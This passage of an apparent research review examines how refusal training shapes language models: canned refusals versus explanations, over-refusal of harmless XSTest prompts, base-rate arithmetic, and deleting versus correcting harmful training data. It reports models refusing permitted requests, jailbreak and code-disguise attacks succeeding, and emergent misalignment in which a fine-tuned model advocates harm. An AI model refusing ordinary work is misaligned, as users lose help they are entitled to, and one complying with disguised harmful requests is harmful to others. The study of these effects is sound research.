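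Adding an explanation after a stock refusal gave no reliable benefit on harmless prompts. Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with four more models, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Across all eight models, the refusal with a rationale beat the bare refusal on XSTest for four and lost for the other four. Rationales without the refusal beat both for all eight. A developer who adds reasons after the stock refusal may therefore gain much less than one who replaces the refusal with reasons.

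Length doesn't explain the difference. The bare refusals averaged 89 characters and the full rationales 361, so Kim and Kim also trained models on only the first sentence of each rationale, which averaged 98 characters. Llama trained this way complied with 74% of XSTest prompts, slightly more than when trained on the full rationales. The ordering also stayed the same when they increased the number of safety examples from 256 to as many as 2,048.

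A more serious doubt is whether the refusals in the training examples were warranted. In one published example, the user asks what happens if someone leaves a fork in a microwave for five minutes. The "rationale", that the metal can spark and start a fire, is the answer to the question. Putting an apology before it teaches the model to refuse a harmless question, while leaving the apology out teaches a good reply. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting misplaced refusals.

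It isn't clear how common such examples were. In a comparable sample of 256 original responses, Kim and Kim's phrase search found an opening refusal followed by an explanation in 222. Putting the other 34 into the common format may have added refusals to requests that the original dataset had answered. But any such refusals can't explain the whole pattern, because moving the refusal from the start of the response to the end kept them all in the data and still raised XSTest compliance from 0.39 to 0.60.

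### A fixed opening without a refusal

Kim and Kim also replaced the refusal before each rationale with "Thank you for asking!", a friendly phrase unrelated to safety. In another test, they replaced the single refusal format with 15 hand-written ones, ranging in style from formal to sympathetic. The table shows compliance with harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model | Stock refusal and rationale | "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | Varied refusals and rationale | Rationale only |
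|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

In Llama, a neutral phrase thanking the user did nearly as much damage as the stock refusal, accounting for 27 of the 32 points lost by adding the refusal. The neutral phrase also accounted for most of the loss in Mistral and Gemma, but only 11 of 28 points in Qwen.

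The likely reason is that the phrase distinguished the safety examples from ordinary Alpaca answers, which rarely begin by thanking the user. The model could therefore learn to use the phrase when a request sounded dangerous and to follow it with a warning. When asked about the cracked pipe, the model thanked the user, warned that working with pipes could be dangerous, and recommended a plumber.

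The varied refusals helped Llama and Mistral, helped Qwen a little, and did not help Gemma. They also made Mistral less safe, raising its compliance with harmful AdvBench requests from 0.01 to 0.10. Varying the wording is therefore a much weaker remedy than leaving the refusal sentence out.

To find out what models learn to associate with the stock refusal, Kim and Kim chose five words that often appear in harmful requests: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. They trained a separate version of each model for each word. In the training data for the "steal" version, for example, only the responses to the roughly 51 requests containing "steal" began with a refusal, and the rest gave only a rationale. They then asked the models 50 harmless questions containing each word.

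Compliance on the chosen word fell in all 20 combinations of word and model, by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 6 points on the other words. So the refusals were largely specific to the chosen word, but some spread to the others. Llama's refusals were less specific for "money". Its compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 0.60 to 0.42 in every version trained for a different word, and to 0.36 in the version trained for "money", a difference of only three of the 50 questions.

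### Were the refusals close calls?

Kim and Kim's measurements also make it possible to check how much the opening-token argument explains. They calculated the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. For probabilities p it is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

An entropy of zero means the model is certain of its first token. On harmless XSTest prompts, Llama's average entropy was 0.25 when the training responses began with a stock refusal and 0.84 when they consisted of rationales alone. On harmful AdvBench requests, the averages were 0.04 and 1.11. On ordinary requests they were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.76.

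The stock refusal does concentrate the model's probability, as the argument assumes. But the average entropy, 0.25, is too low for most of the false refusals to have been as close as the one in the invented example, where the entropy is about 1.9. If no first token has a probability above 50%, the entropy must be at least log 2, or 0.69, so this could have been true of at most about 36% of XSTest prompts. The model failed to comply with 61% of them. So for at least a quarter of all the prompts, it failed to comply after a first token that it had given a probability of at least 50%.

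Training on the stock refusal sentence often gave these models a firm tendency to refuse. Kim and Kim used greedy decoding, which can make a weak tendency look firm. Sampling more freely would have changed some replies but left many refusals in place.

### Over-refusal without refusal examples

*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* concludes that stock refusals don't cause over-refusal, although these experiments seem to show that they do. Early in training, the models given the penalty instead of refusals rarely refused harmless prompts but weren't very safe. As they became safer, they refused more of the 250 pseudo-harmful prompts in XSTest. When the researchers plotted over-refusal against safety, these models fell along the same curve as models trained on safe responses.

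That result shows that over-refusal can occur without a refusal sentence, but Kim and Kim show that a refusal sentence makes it worse.

The two papers disagree about whether a developer can avoid the trade-off. If every training method falls on one curve, a model can become more willing to answer harmless prompts only by becoming less safe. Kim and Kim's models don't fit such a curve. Replacing a refusal and rationale with a request-specific rationale raised Llama's XSTest compliance from 0.39 to 0.80, while harmful compliance on the two direct tests rose by two or three points.

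Kim and Kim provide better evidence on wording than the earlier experiment, because they changed only the wording. The earlier experiment compared a penalty with a set of safe responses, most of which began with a refusal and then gave an explanation. It included no models trained on explanations alone, so it couldn't have shown that such models fall on a different curve.

The penalty may also share the main weakness of a canned refusal. It lowers the probability of a harmful answer without teaching the model what was wrong with the request or what a good reply would be. That probability has to shift to other responses, probably including refusals like those in the pretraining data. This is conjecture, but it would explain why the two methods gave such similar results.

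A third account returns to the way training on one request changes the replies to others. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why models still refuse harmless prompts when the training data include such prompts with proper answers. They studied gradients, which give the direction and size of the adjustment that each example calls for. For a harmless prompt, let M be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of the helpful answer. One training step on harmful examples changes M by approximately

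$$\Delta M \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\ \bar g_{\text{harm}} \rangle$$

Here η is the step size, and the angle brackets measure how far two gradients point the same way. The ḡ labeled "harm" is the average gradient from the harmful examples. The other two gradients are for teaching the model to refuse the harmless prompt and to answer it. If the average harmful gradient aligns more with the refusal gradient than with the answer gradient, M rises and the model becomes relatively more likely to refuse the harmless prompt.

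The researchers found this in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from harmful examples were also very similar to one another, so they added up instead of cancelling out. Gradients from ordinary examples were more varied.

Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because refusing a harmless prompt and refusing a harmful one require many of the same words. For the same reason, hundreds of identical refusals should produce more similar gradients than hundreds of answers that each discuss a different request. Repeating "Thank you for asking!" could have the same effect, even though it doesn't express a refusal. This link between the two papers is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment that measures gradients while varying only the wording.

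### Refusals trained without their requests

All of this assumes that the model learns from the pairing of a request with a refusal. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on answers without the requests, preceded only by a marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Human raters still found most of the models' replies to 805 test requests acceptable.

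The researchers then mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers, again without any requests. The refusals, taken from the safety dataset that Kim and Kim later used, explained why the assistant was refusing. The trained models refused harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. If they had learned only how common refusals were, they would have refused about 9%, 17% or 33% of both kinds. With enough refusals in the training data, their refusal rates came close to those of models trained on the usual pairs of requests and responses.

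Their false refusal rates were also about the same. A model can therefore over-refuse without ever having seen a request such as "How do I kill someone?" paired with an apology. The keyword experiment shows that pairing refusals with particular words makes over-refusal worse for those words, but these pairings can't be the only cause.

An and colleagues take their results as evidence that the models had already learned to understand requests in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on answers mainly taught them what sort of reply to give. The refusals in the training data also contained clues about the missing requests, such as an explanation that counterfeiting is illegal. The experiment didn't include refusals as brief as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request," which reveals almost nothing about the request. A model trained on canned refusals without requests might be less selective about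 what it refuses, or it might still rely on what it had already learned about which requests people usually turn down.

This suggests that the refusal text matters more than the flagged request when a developer is choosing between deleting unsafe examples and replacing them with refusals. Deleting the harmful requests wouldn't prevent over-refusal if the dataset still contained many refusals from other sources.

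### Harm, or only when to refuse

If a pretrained model already recognises many harmful requests, refusal training may teach it little about harm and may only teach it when to refuse. Researchers have tested whether recognising harm is distinct from refusing by looking for separate directions for harm and refusal in models' internal activity.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the activity of chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, which is part of the standard formatting that follows each request. They compared the activity on harmful requests that a model had refused with the activity on harmless ones it had answered, then checked which of the two the activity on mishandled requests more closely resembled.

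At the end of the request, the model's activity was grouped by whether the request was harmful. When the model went on to refuse a harmless request, its activity at this point resembled its activity for other harmless requests. Just before the reply, the activity was grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the same request now resembled other refused ones. In such cases the model seems to have correctly represented the request as harmless and refused it anyway.

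They also tested whether the two directions have different effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

The first result is convincing, since a push toward refusal alone shouldn't make a model output "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret because refusals often begin with "No", so the refusal direction might have produced that word without any judgement about harm. Zhao and colleagues confirmed, in reply to a reader's question, that the refusal rate they plotted for this second test was the share of "No" replies.

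The harmfulness directions also varied more across risk categories than the refusal directions did, which could help explain how refusal spreads between subjects. If fine-tuning strengthens a general tendency to refuse instead of improving the model's recognition of harm in one category, training on burglary examples could also make the model refuse more medical questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the spread of unsafe behaviour after fine-tuning, and leave open whether safety training teaches models about harm or only about refusing.

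Chen, Hao and colleagues saw a related pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. In two-dimensional plots of the model's internal representations, harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts were separate at one middle layer but increasingly overlapped in later layers, closer to the output. The representations have many more dimensions than the plots show, so groups that overlap in a plot may still be separate in other dimensions.

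The best evidence on where each ability comes from concerns OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tracked a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes moral from neutral text. By the end of pretraining, this direction had almost exactly reached the form pretraining was moving it towards, with a similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical. Fine-tuning rotated it once but didn't rebuild it. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, so post-training had largely created it.

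Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the model's activity between 42 matched pairs of requests to see what affected its decisions. Swapping more of the model's moral representation changed its moral judgements more, but the effect on refusals soon levelled off at about what a single direction for harm could produce. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to be unaffected by most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

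This finding may not apply to all models. The causal test covered only OLMo-3, and a simpler version of the test suggested that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B draws on broader moral content. The result for Qwen was unclear.

Models' outward behaviour also shows that recognising harm and refusing are different skills. *Safety for Whom? Benchmarking Understanding Beyond Refusal in Egocentric Multimodal Assistants* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly titled study of political refusals, asks models to identify both what a user intends to do and the harm that would follow. Gemini-3-flash-preview, a Google model, did so for 70.7% of the requests but still answered half. No open model understood more than about half of the requests. A refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish a model that misses the harm from one that recognises it and helps anyway.

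A canned refusal probably teaches a model mainly when to refuse. It can work well if training connects the refusal to a sense of harm that the model already has. But the refusal sentence doesn't ensure that connection, and training can also connect it to what Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers, the harmless parts of harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that deliberately links the harmfulness and refusal directions. If the sense of harm does come mostly from pretraining, explanations of harm may be more useful during pretraining, for instance as moral education data, than after the model has formed its concepts, though this is also conjecture.

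### When safety filters learn the same shortcut

Refusal wording can mislead the models that check other models' answers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets used to train safety filters. WildGuardMix had 21,286 labelled responses to harmful requests, and all 10,651 refusals among them were labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful".

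Most of those labels are probably right, since a plain refusal does no harm. But a filter can learn from this pattern to label an answer safe because it is worded like a refusal, and filters trained on these datasets did so to some extent. Filters trained on a dataset with more varied safe responses, such as explanations of the danger and offers of other help, did so much less.

Kim and Kim's experiments showed the same kind of shortcut. When one sort of example always has the same wording, a model can rely on the wording instead of the content. This also means that a developer can't use such a filter to check substituted refusals. The filter would always pass a refusal to a harmless question about locks as safe, because it checks whether an answer is harmful, not whether the user should have received a better one.

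### What refusing might teach a model about itself

Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses the example of always recommending professional help to warn about lessons like "I should protect myself", the last explanation in the opening table. A fixed refusal sentence might teach the same lesson. In ordinary writing, people who decline without giving a reason are often following orders or avoiding blame, and a model might associate the refusal with such speakers.

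No published experiment appears to have tested whether training a model on refusals changes its self-image. The closest evidence is about influence in the opposite direction: Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that whether two small chat models express a refusal depends partly on how they represent their own persona. That makes a connection between refusal and self-image more believable, but it doesn't show that refusal training changes the self-image.

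Replies such as the one about the plumber are weak evidence of self-protection. The model trained with "Thank you for asking!" also sent the user to a plumber, although its training data contained no stock refusals. The rationales in the safety data often advise people to seek professional help, and the model may have copied that advice.

A proper test would fine-tune one copy of a model on harmful requests answered with canned refusals, a second on the same requests answered with request-specific explanations, and a third on data with those requests deleted. Researchers could then give each copy harmless situations where the reply that avoids blame differs from the one that helps the user, such as a worried parent asking whether a child's fever needs a doctor tonight. If the copy trained on canned refusals chose the self-protective reply more often, even on subjects far from its training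 data, the constitution's concern would apply to refusals too. Researchers would also need to count ordinary over-refusal separately, because a model that has only learned to refuse requests containing alarming words could give the same evasive reply without any change in how it represents itself.

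## How the share of refusals in training differs from real use

A model also learns from its training data how common refusals are. The share of refusals in that data is often far higher than the share of real requests that should be refused. This mismatch hardly affects how the model responds to clearly harmless or harmful requests, but it can make the model refuse ambiguous requests too readily.

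### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the requests it receives in use. In a request shift, users ask about different things or word their requests differently. In a base-rate shift, the share of requests that should be refused changes. In an answer shift, the right answer to the same request changes. For example, López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may share a base model but need different rules for political requests.

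| Shift | What deletion does | What substitution does |
|---|---|---|
| Request shift | Makes the flagged kinds of request rarer | Nothing, since every request stays |
| Base-rate shift | Lowers the share of harmful requests | Makes refusal look right more often than it is, if some refusals are wrong |
| Answer shift | Nothing, if the filter scores only requests | Gives some harmless requests a refusal as their answer |

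Deletion reweights the requests, as in the missing-data formulas, and lowers the base rate, because any useful filter removes a larger share of the harmful requests than of the harmless ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests on one topic, deletion cut the base rate from 12% to zero. Substitution kept all 1,000 requests but replaced 200 answers with refusals, though only 120 requests should have been refused. The 80 wrong refusals are an answer shift, and they raise the share of refusals in training from the correct 12% to 20%.

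Substitution would cause none of these shifts if a developer applied a perfect filter to a fair sample of real requests. But developers often add harmful requests on purpose. Bianchi and colleagues took theirs from a collection of hired workers' attempts to get harmful replies out of a model. Safety examples made up 20% of the smallest datasets that Kim and Kim used. The share of refusals in such datasets can be very different from the share in real use, even if every refusal is correct.

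### Correcting for a changed base rate

If the training data have the wrong base rate, Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. The odds that a request deserves a refusal are the product of two factors. One is the odds for requests in general, which depend only on the base rate. The other is how much more often a request like this one occurs among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If the second factor is the same in training and in use, only the first needs correcting. With a base rate of πₜ in training and πᵤ in use,

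$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds in training} \times \frac{\pi_u/(1-\pi_u)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

Suppose 10% of training examples are refusals, all of them correct, and 0.1% of real requests are harmful. The base-rate odds of a harmful request are then 1 to 9 in training and 1 to 999 in use, so they differ by a factor of 111. The table shows how this difference affects the model's estimates.

| Chance of needing refusal, judged from training | True chance in use |
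|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

When the model estimates a 50% chance that a request needs refusal, the true chance is about 0.9%, or 1 in 112. A refusal would be more likely right than wrong only if the model's estimate were above 99%.

These figures are for a model whose probabilities match its training data exactly. A language model doesn't usually output the chance that a request is harmful, so the closest measure is the probability it assigns to a refusal. As shown earlier, greedy decoding can make a model refuse every time even when that probability is below one half, and ordinary decoding doesn't correct for the base rate first.

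### When harmful or harmless requests don't look alike

The correction assumes that the proportions of harmful and harmless requests may differ between training and use, but that each kind of request looks the same in both. But harmful requests in use can look different from those in training, and so can harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes safety filters that wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. None of the questions was harmful. Larger versions of the filter generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the researchers attribute much of the problem to the filters' limited ability. Still, a single false alarm rate would badly mislead a developer whose users include research chemists.

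Harmful requests vary as well, because attackers disguise them. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) tests models on 200 harmful questions, each presented in several disguises. After ordinary safety training, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 41.0% of the questions when they came with a known jailbreak prompt and 86.0% when they were hidden inside a code-completion task.

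A disguised harmful request looks harmless by the standards of the training data. Correcting for a low base rate of harmful requests would make the model even less likely to refuse it. Attackers can also reword a request after a refusal, so the harmful requests a model receives depend partly on what it already refuses.

If words like "kill" and "shoot" appear in training almost only in harmful requests, the model will treat them as stronger evidence of harm than they are in real use. It will then overestimate the chance that a question about killing weeds is harmful, even after the base-rate correction, because that correction adjusts every estimate by the same factor.

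### A million requests

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. The table shows how it would handle a million requests at four base rates. All figures are illustrative.

| Harmful requests | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 20,000 | 19,800 | 9,800 | 33% |
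| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 8% |

The last row has the same base rate as the training data in the example above. A developer who tested the model on a held-out part of that data would find that 8% of its refusals were wrong. Among real users, where the base rate is 0.1%, about 91% of its refusals would be wrong. A filter's precision falls in the same way when harmful text is rare.

Most users would still rarely see a wrong refusal, since the model answers 99% of harmless requests. But someone who asks about chemistry or medicine every day would see many more than someone who asks for recipes.

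Few published figures show how often users make requests that a model should refuse. The closest come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates are similar in size to the 0.1% in the example, but they count messages from people in distress, who usually need a careful answer rather than a refusal, and leave out requests for malware or help with fraud.

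There is also some evidence for a higher rate. Wróbel and colleagues tested filters on 3,000 prompts from Polish users, and the filters' false alarm rates and precision together imply that at least 2% of the prompts were harmful. Their definition of harm may not match what deserves a refusal, and other services may attract different users. At a base rate of 2%, the correction shrinks from 111-fold to about fivefold. A request that the model rates 50% likely to need refusal would then have a true chance of about 16%, so the model would still overestimate the need for refusal, but by much less.

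Rare events are also hard to count. If a detector flags one in a thousand harmless messages, the measured rate will be 0.1% even when no message is harmful. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

Scores on safety tests can't fill this gap, because developers often choose the hardest cases for them. For its GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI built tests around requests that the previous models had handled poorly. The company says the results are "not prevalence weighted" and don't reflect how safely the models perform in real use.

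### What happens as the number of refusals grows

By this arithmetic, over-refusal should increase as refusals become more common in training. Experiments by Bianchi and colleagues in 2023 provided early evidence. As few as 100 safety examples made harmful replies less common, and 500 to 1,000 improved safety substantially. The overly cautious model described earlier was trained on 2,000, about 9% of its data, and the newer models in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* already over-refused at about half that share. Bianchi and colleagues didn't test larger amounts, but they expected that at some point a model would start refusing even very safe instructions.

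Kim and Kim varied the number of safety examples further, from 256 to 2,048 alongside 1,024 ordinary ones, raising their share from 20% to 67%. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts each model complied with at the smallest and largest numbers of safety examples.

| Model | Refusal only | Refusal and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.16 | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.71 → 0.70 |
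| Mistral-7B | 0.56 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.20 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.65 → 0.54 |

Compliance fell in every case, but by very different amounts. In Llama, adding more bare refusals lowered it by 32 points, while adding more rationales lowered it by only one. The harmful requests were the same for all three kinds of response, so the drops should have been similar if only the base rate of harmful requests mattered. In Llama, the repeated refusal sentence seems to matter more than the number of harmful requests. Gemma and Qwen fit the base-rate explanation better, since rationales alone lowered their compliance by 8 and 11 points, almost the same as bare refusals.

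Adding a rationale after the refusal made over-refusal worse in three of these four models when the training data included 256 safety examples. With 2,048 examples, it reduced over-refusal in all four, though by only two points in Mistral and Gemma.

The extra refusals improved safety only slightly on direct harmful requests. As the number of bare refusals grew eightfold, Llama's harmful compliance fell from 0.03 to 0.01 on AdvBench and from 0.02 to zero on MaliciousInstruct. Harmful compliance was already close to zero on both tests, so the results don't rule out a benefit against more sophisticated attacks.

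This experiment can't separate the effect of the share of refusals from the effect of their number, because the number of ordinary examples stayed the same. A cleaner test would train one set of models with more of both kinds of example, in the same proportion, and another set with more refusals only.

The number of examples isn't always a good measure of how much refusal training a model gets. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* proposes training a model to break off a harmful answer at any point, by teaching it to produce the word "sorry" after every token of the answer instead of only at the start of the reply. This cut the large Llama 3 model's average attack success rate from 70.6% under ordinary safety training to 8.8%. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%, even though the method used only 3,000 harmful requests alongside 60,000 ordinary examples.

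### Adding borderline examples

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models over-refused partly because the training data contained too few harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports the effect of adding such requests. With 200 prompts from XSTest in the training data, over-refusal fell from 64.0% to 18.0%, but the average attack success rate rose by about half, from 8.8% to 13.2%.

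A changed base rate can't explain that improvement, because the 200 prompts made up about 0.3% of the data and left the share of harmful requests at almost exactly 4.7%. They did change the model's evidence about requests near the boundary. A few hundred examples there can apparently help more than thousands of additional ordinary ones might, which fits the finding by Xue and colleagues that 248 matched harmless examples worked better than about 22,000 generic ones.

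However, the test used the rest of XSTest, whose prompts follow a few patterns, such as figurative uses of "kill" and words with two meanings. A model could learn these patterns from the 200 training examples without getting better at recognising harmless requests in general. The test may also have been small. If all 200 examples came from XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, only 50 harmless prompts were left for testing.

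López-Ávila and colleagues greatly reduced false refusals by adding answered factual political questions to the training data. This is better evidence of generalisation because the test questions came from a separate set of source prompts, although the same generator turned both sets into matched pairs and the researchers hadn't fully checked for near-duplicates. However, the result isn't evidence of how the model would handle questions that real people wrote.

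Another way to compensate for too many refusals is to give harmful examples less weight in the loss. Chen and colleagues considered and rejected this in their work on gradients, because harmful examples provide the safety training and reducing their weight might make the model comply with harmful requests. They kept those examples at full weight and changed how the model learned from borderline ones.

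The method first finds the few directions that account for most of the gradients from harmful examples. When the model trains on a borderline example, the method removes those directions from the update. An extra loss term pushes the model's representations of harmful and borderline requests apart. Together, these steps gave relative improvements of up to 14.03% on over-refusal and up to 1.20% on safety over the next-best methods. The method still requires collecting borderline examples with proper answers.

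### When extra refusals are worth the cost

Some developers may want a model that refuses more often than the true base rate would justify. The earlier test for substituted refusals also works for a single request. With H for the cost of a harmful answer, C for the cost of a wrong refusal and p now for the true chance that the request is harmful, refusing has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

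If a harmful answer and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the threshold for refusing is 50%. The threshold falls to about 9% if a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, and to about 0.9% if it is 111 times as bad.

A model trained on 10% refusals and used where 0.1% of requests are harmful will start refusing when it estimates a 50% chance that a request is harmful. The true chance at that point is 0.9%, as in the base-rate example. The inflated share of refusals therefore makes the model behave as if a harmful answer were 111 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If 2% of real requests are harmful, the ratio is about 5.

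A ratio of 111 may be far too low for dangerous pathogens and is far too high for rude limericks. An inflated share of refusals is therefore reasonable for some subjects, but it makes little sense to apply the same share to every subject. A developer could keep or add many refusals where the possible harm is severe and far fewer where it is mild. The developer would still need to include harmless questions with answers on the severe subjects, to limit how much the model avoids those topics.

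By the same reasoning, deleting every harmful request reduces their share of the fine-tuning data to zero, as if harmful answers did no damage. A developer could justify this only if the model can't produce the dangerous answer anyway, or if it learns to refuse from other data.

In the political experiment, adding the factual questions cut wrong refusals by 28.8 percentage points, but also cut correct refusals of closely matched harmful requests by 4.2 points. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, leaving those questions out would be better only if failing to refuse a harmful request were at least seven times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one. If there were ten harmless political questions for every harmful one, it would have to be about 70 times as bad.

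For the 200 XSTest examples, the equivalent ratio is about 10 when harmful and borderline requests are equally common. The harmful requests in that calculation were all deliberate attacks, which are probably much rarer in ordinary use than harmless questions with alarming words. The rarer attacks are, the more harm each successful one must do to justify leaving out the borderline examples.

Developers can also lower C, making each mistake less harmful, instead of accepting many harmful ones. OpenAI tolerates some false alarms when it looks for conversations that involve a risk of suicide, because a stricter detector would miss too many of these conversations. It also routes sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. Someone whose message is rerouted by mistake still gets an answer, so OpenAI can act on much weaker evidence than it would need for a refusal.

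## Experiments comparing deletion with replacement

Few experiments have compared deletion directly with replacement, but several groups did so in 2025 and 2026. Replacement usually did better, though the replacement text was rarely a refusal.

### Deleting, rewriting and refusing in pretraining

Maini and colleagues compared deletion with replacement in pretraining, using models with 1.7 billion parameters and three kinds of text: pages graded 0 for harm, rewritten pages (grades 1 to 3) and RefuseWeb dialogues (grades 4 and 5). Each refusal in the dialogues gave a reason instead of using a canned response.

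They also made a dataset called Moral Education by having a language model turn RefuseWeb dialogues into short articles of the kind an ethics blog or school website might publish. The model had to keep the point of the assistant's refusal, write in the third person, and focus on the principle rather than the particular exchange. A page of instructions for stealing passwords might first become a conversation in which a teacher declines to help a student, and then an article about why people's accounts are private.

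After pretraining, every model was fine-tuned on the same ordinary conversations and safety data, including refusals. All of them then complied with almost no harmful requests, so the test showed little difference between them. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them once more, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and repeated the test. Harmless training like this can undo a model's tendency to refuse, and the table shows how much of that tendency was lost.

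| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics training | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All web pages, unchanged | 38.8% | – |
| Only pages graded 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

Deleting every page with any trace of harm left the model somewhat easier to attack than keeping everything. Three additions then each made it safer. Maini and colleagues write that the last one, moral education, brought the largest gain, but it made the smallest difference of the three. The model only reached its lowest rate of successful attacks after that step. This doesn't show that moral education is the weakest addition, because there was less left to improve by then, and it might have done more if it had been added first.

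The additions weren't matched in size either. The rewritten pages alone form a dataset of more than 100 billion tokens. The moral education articles are based on the same pages as the refusals, so the last step added more text on the same subjects as well as a different kind of text. A fair comparison of the two formats would add equal amounts of each to the training data of separate models.

The step from 33.6% to 25.1% is the most relevant here. If each mix builds on the pages graded 0, as the paper's benchmark results imply, the pages graded 4 and 5 are absent before this step and replaced with refusals after it. On that reading, replacing very harmful pages with refusals beat deleting them by 8.5 points. These refusals included reasons, though. The measure also counts only harmful requests, so a model that had become more reluctant to answer anything would also have scored well.

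The paper contradicts itself on over-refusal. Its introduction says that over-refusal modestly reduces helpfulness, but the results section finds no apparent reduction, and a caption describes the safety-pretrained model as more helpful with harmless requests that sound harmful. The test used only 300 such requests, so a refusal rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about ±4.5 percentage points, and the test could easily miss a modest increase. The later audit by Minder and colleagues found a high rate of over-refusal in one of the finished models, but much of it seemed to come from fine-tuning.

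### Correcting the same answers

A cleaner design keeps the examples the same and changes only what happens to them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) used this design with bad medical advice. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the experiment that gave the effect its name, a model trained to write insecure code also began to advocate harm to humans.

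Epifano mixed 6,849 medical questions that had bad answers with 6,849 ordinary conversations, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the mixture. Epifano randomly selected a quarter of the bad answers, 1,712 in all. One version of the dataset kept them, one dropped them along with their questions, and one replaced each with a new answer to the same question. Another model wrote the replacements, following instructions to make them accurate and safe and keep roughly the original length and tone. Training ran for 857 steps on every version, so deletion didn't reduce the amount of training.

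The trained models then answered each of 56 open-ended questions 20 times. A judge model marked an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Epifano repeated the experiment with a tenth of the bad answers, and again with half of them. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Share of bad answers treated | Deleted | Corrected |
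|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deletion barely helped, even when half of the bad advice was gone. Correcting a quarter of it did more than deleting half.

The estimates are uncertain because they come from only three runs. When a quarter of the answers were treated, the rate was 7.3 points lower with correction than with deletion (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2). When half were treated, the gap was 12.3 points (10.0 to 14.5). The gap at 10% could be due to chance. Deleting a quarter of the answers might have lowered the rate by as much as 5.4 points or raised it by as much as 2.0, so Epifano treats the effect of deletion as unresolved and does not conclude that there is none.

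Correction also led to better medical answers than deletion did. On 200 new medical questions, the model trained with a quarter of the bad answers corrected scored 12.9 points higher out of 100 than the one trained with the same answers deleted. When half were corrected or deleted, the difference was 26.1 points.

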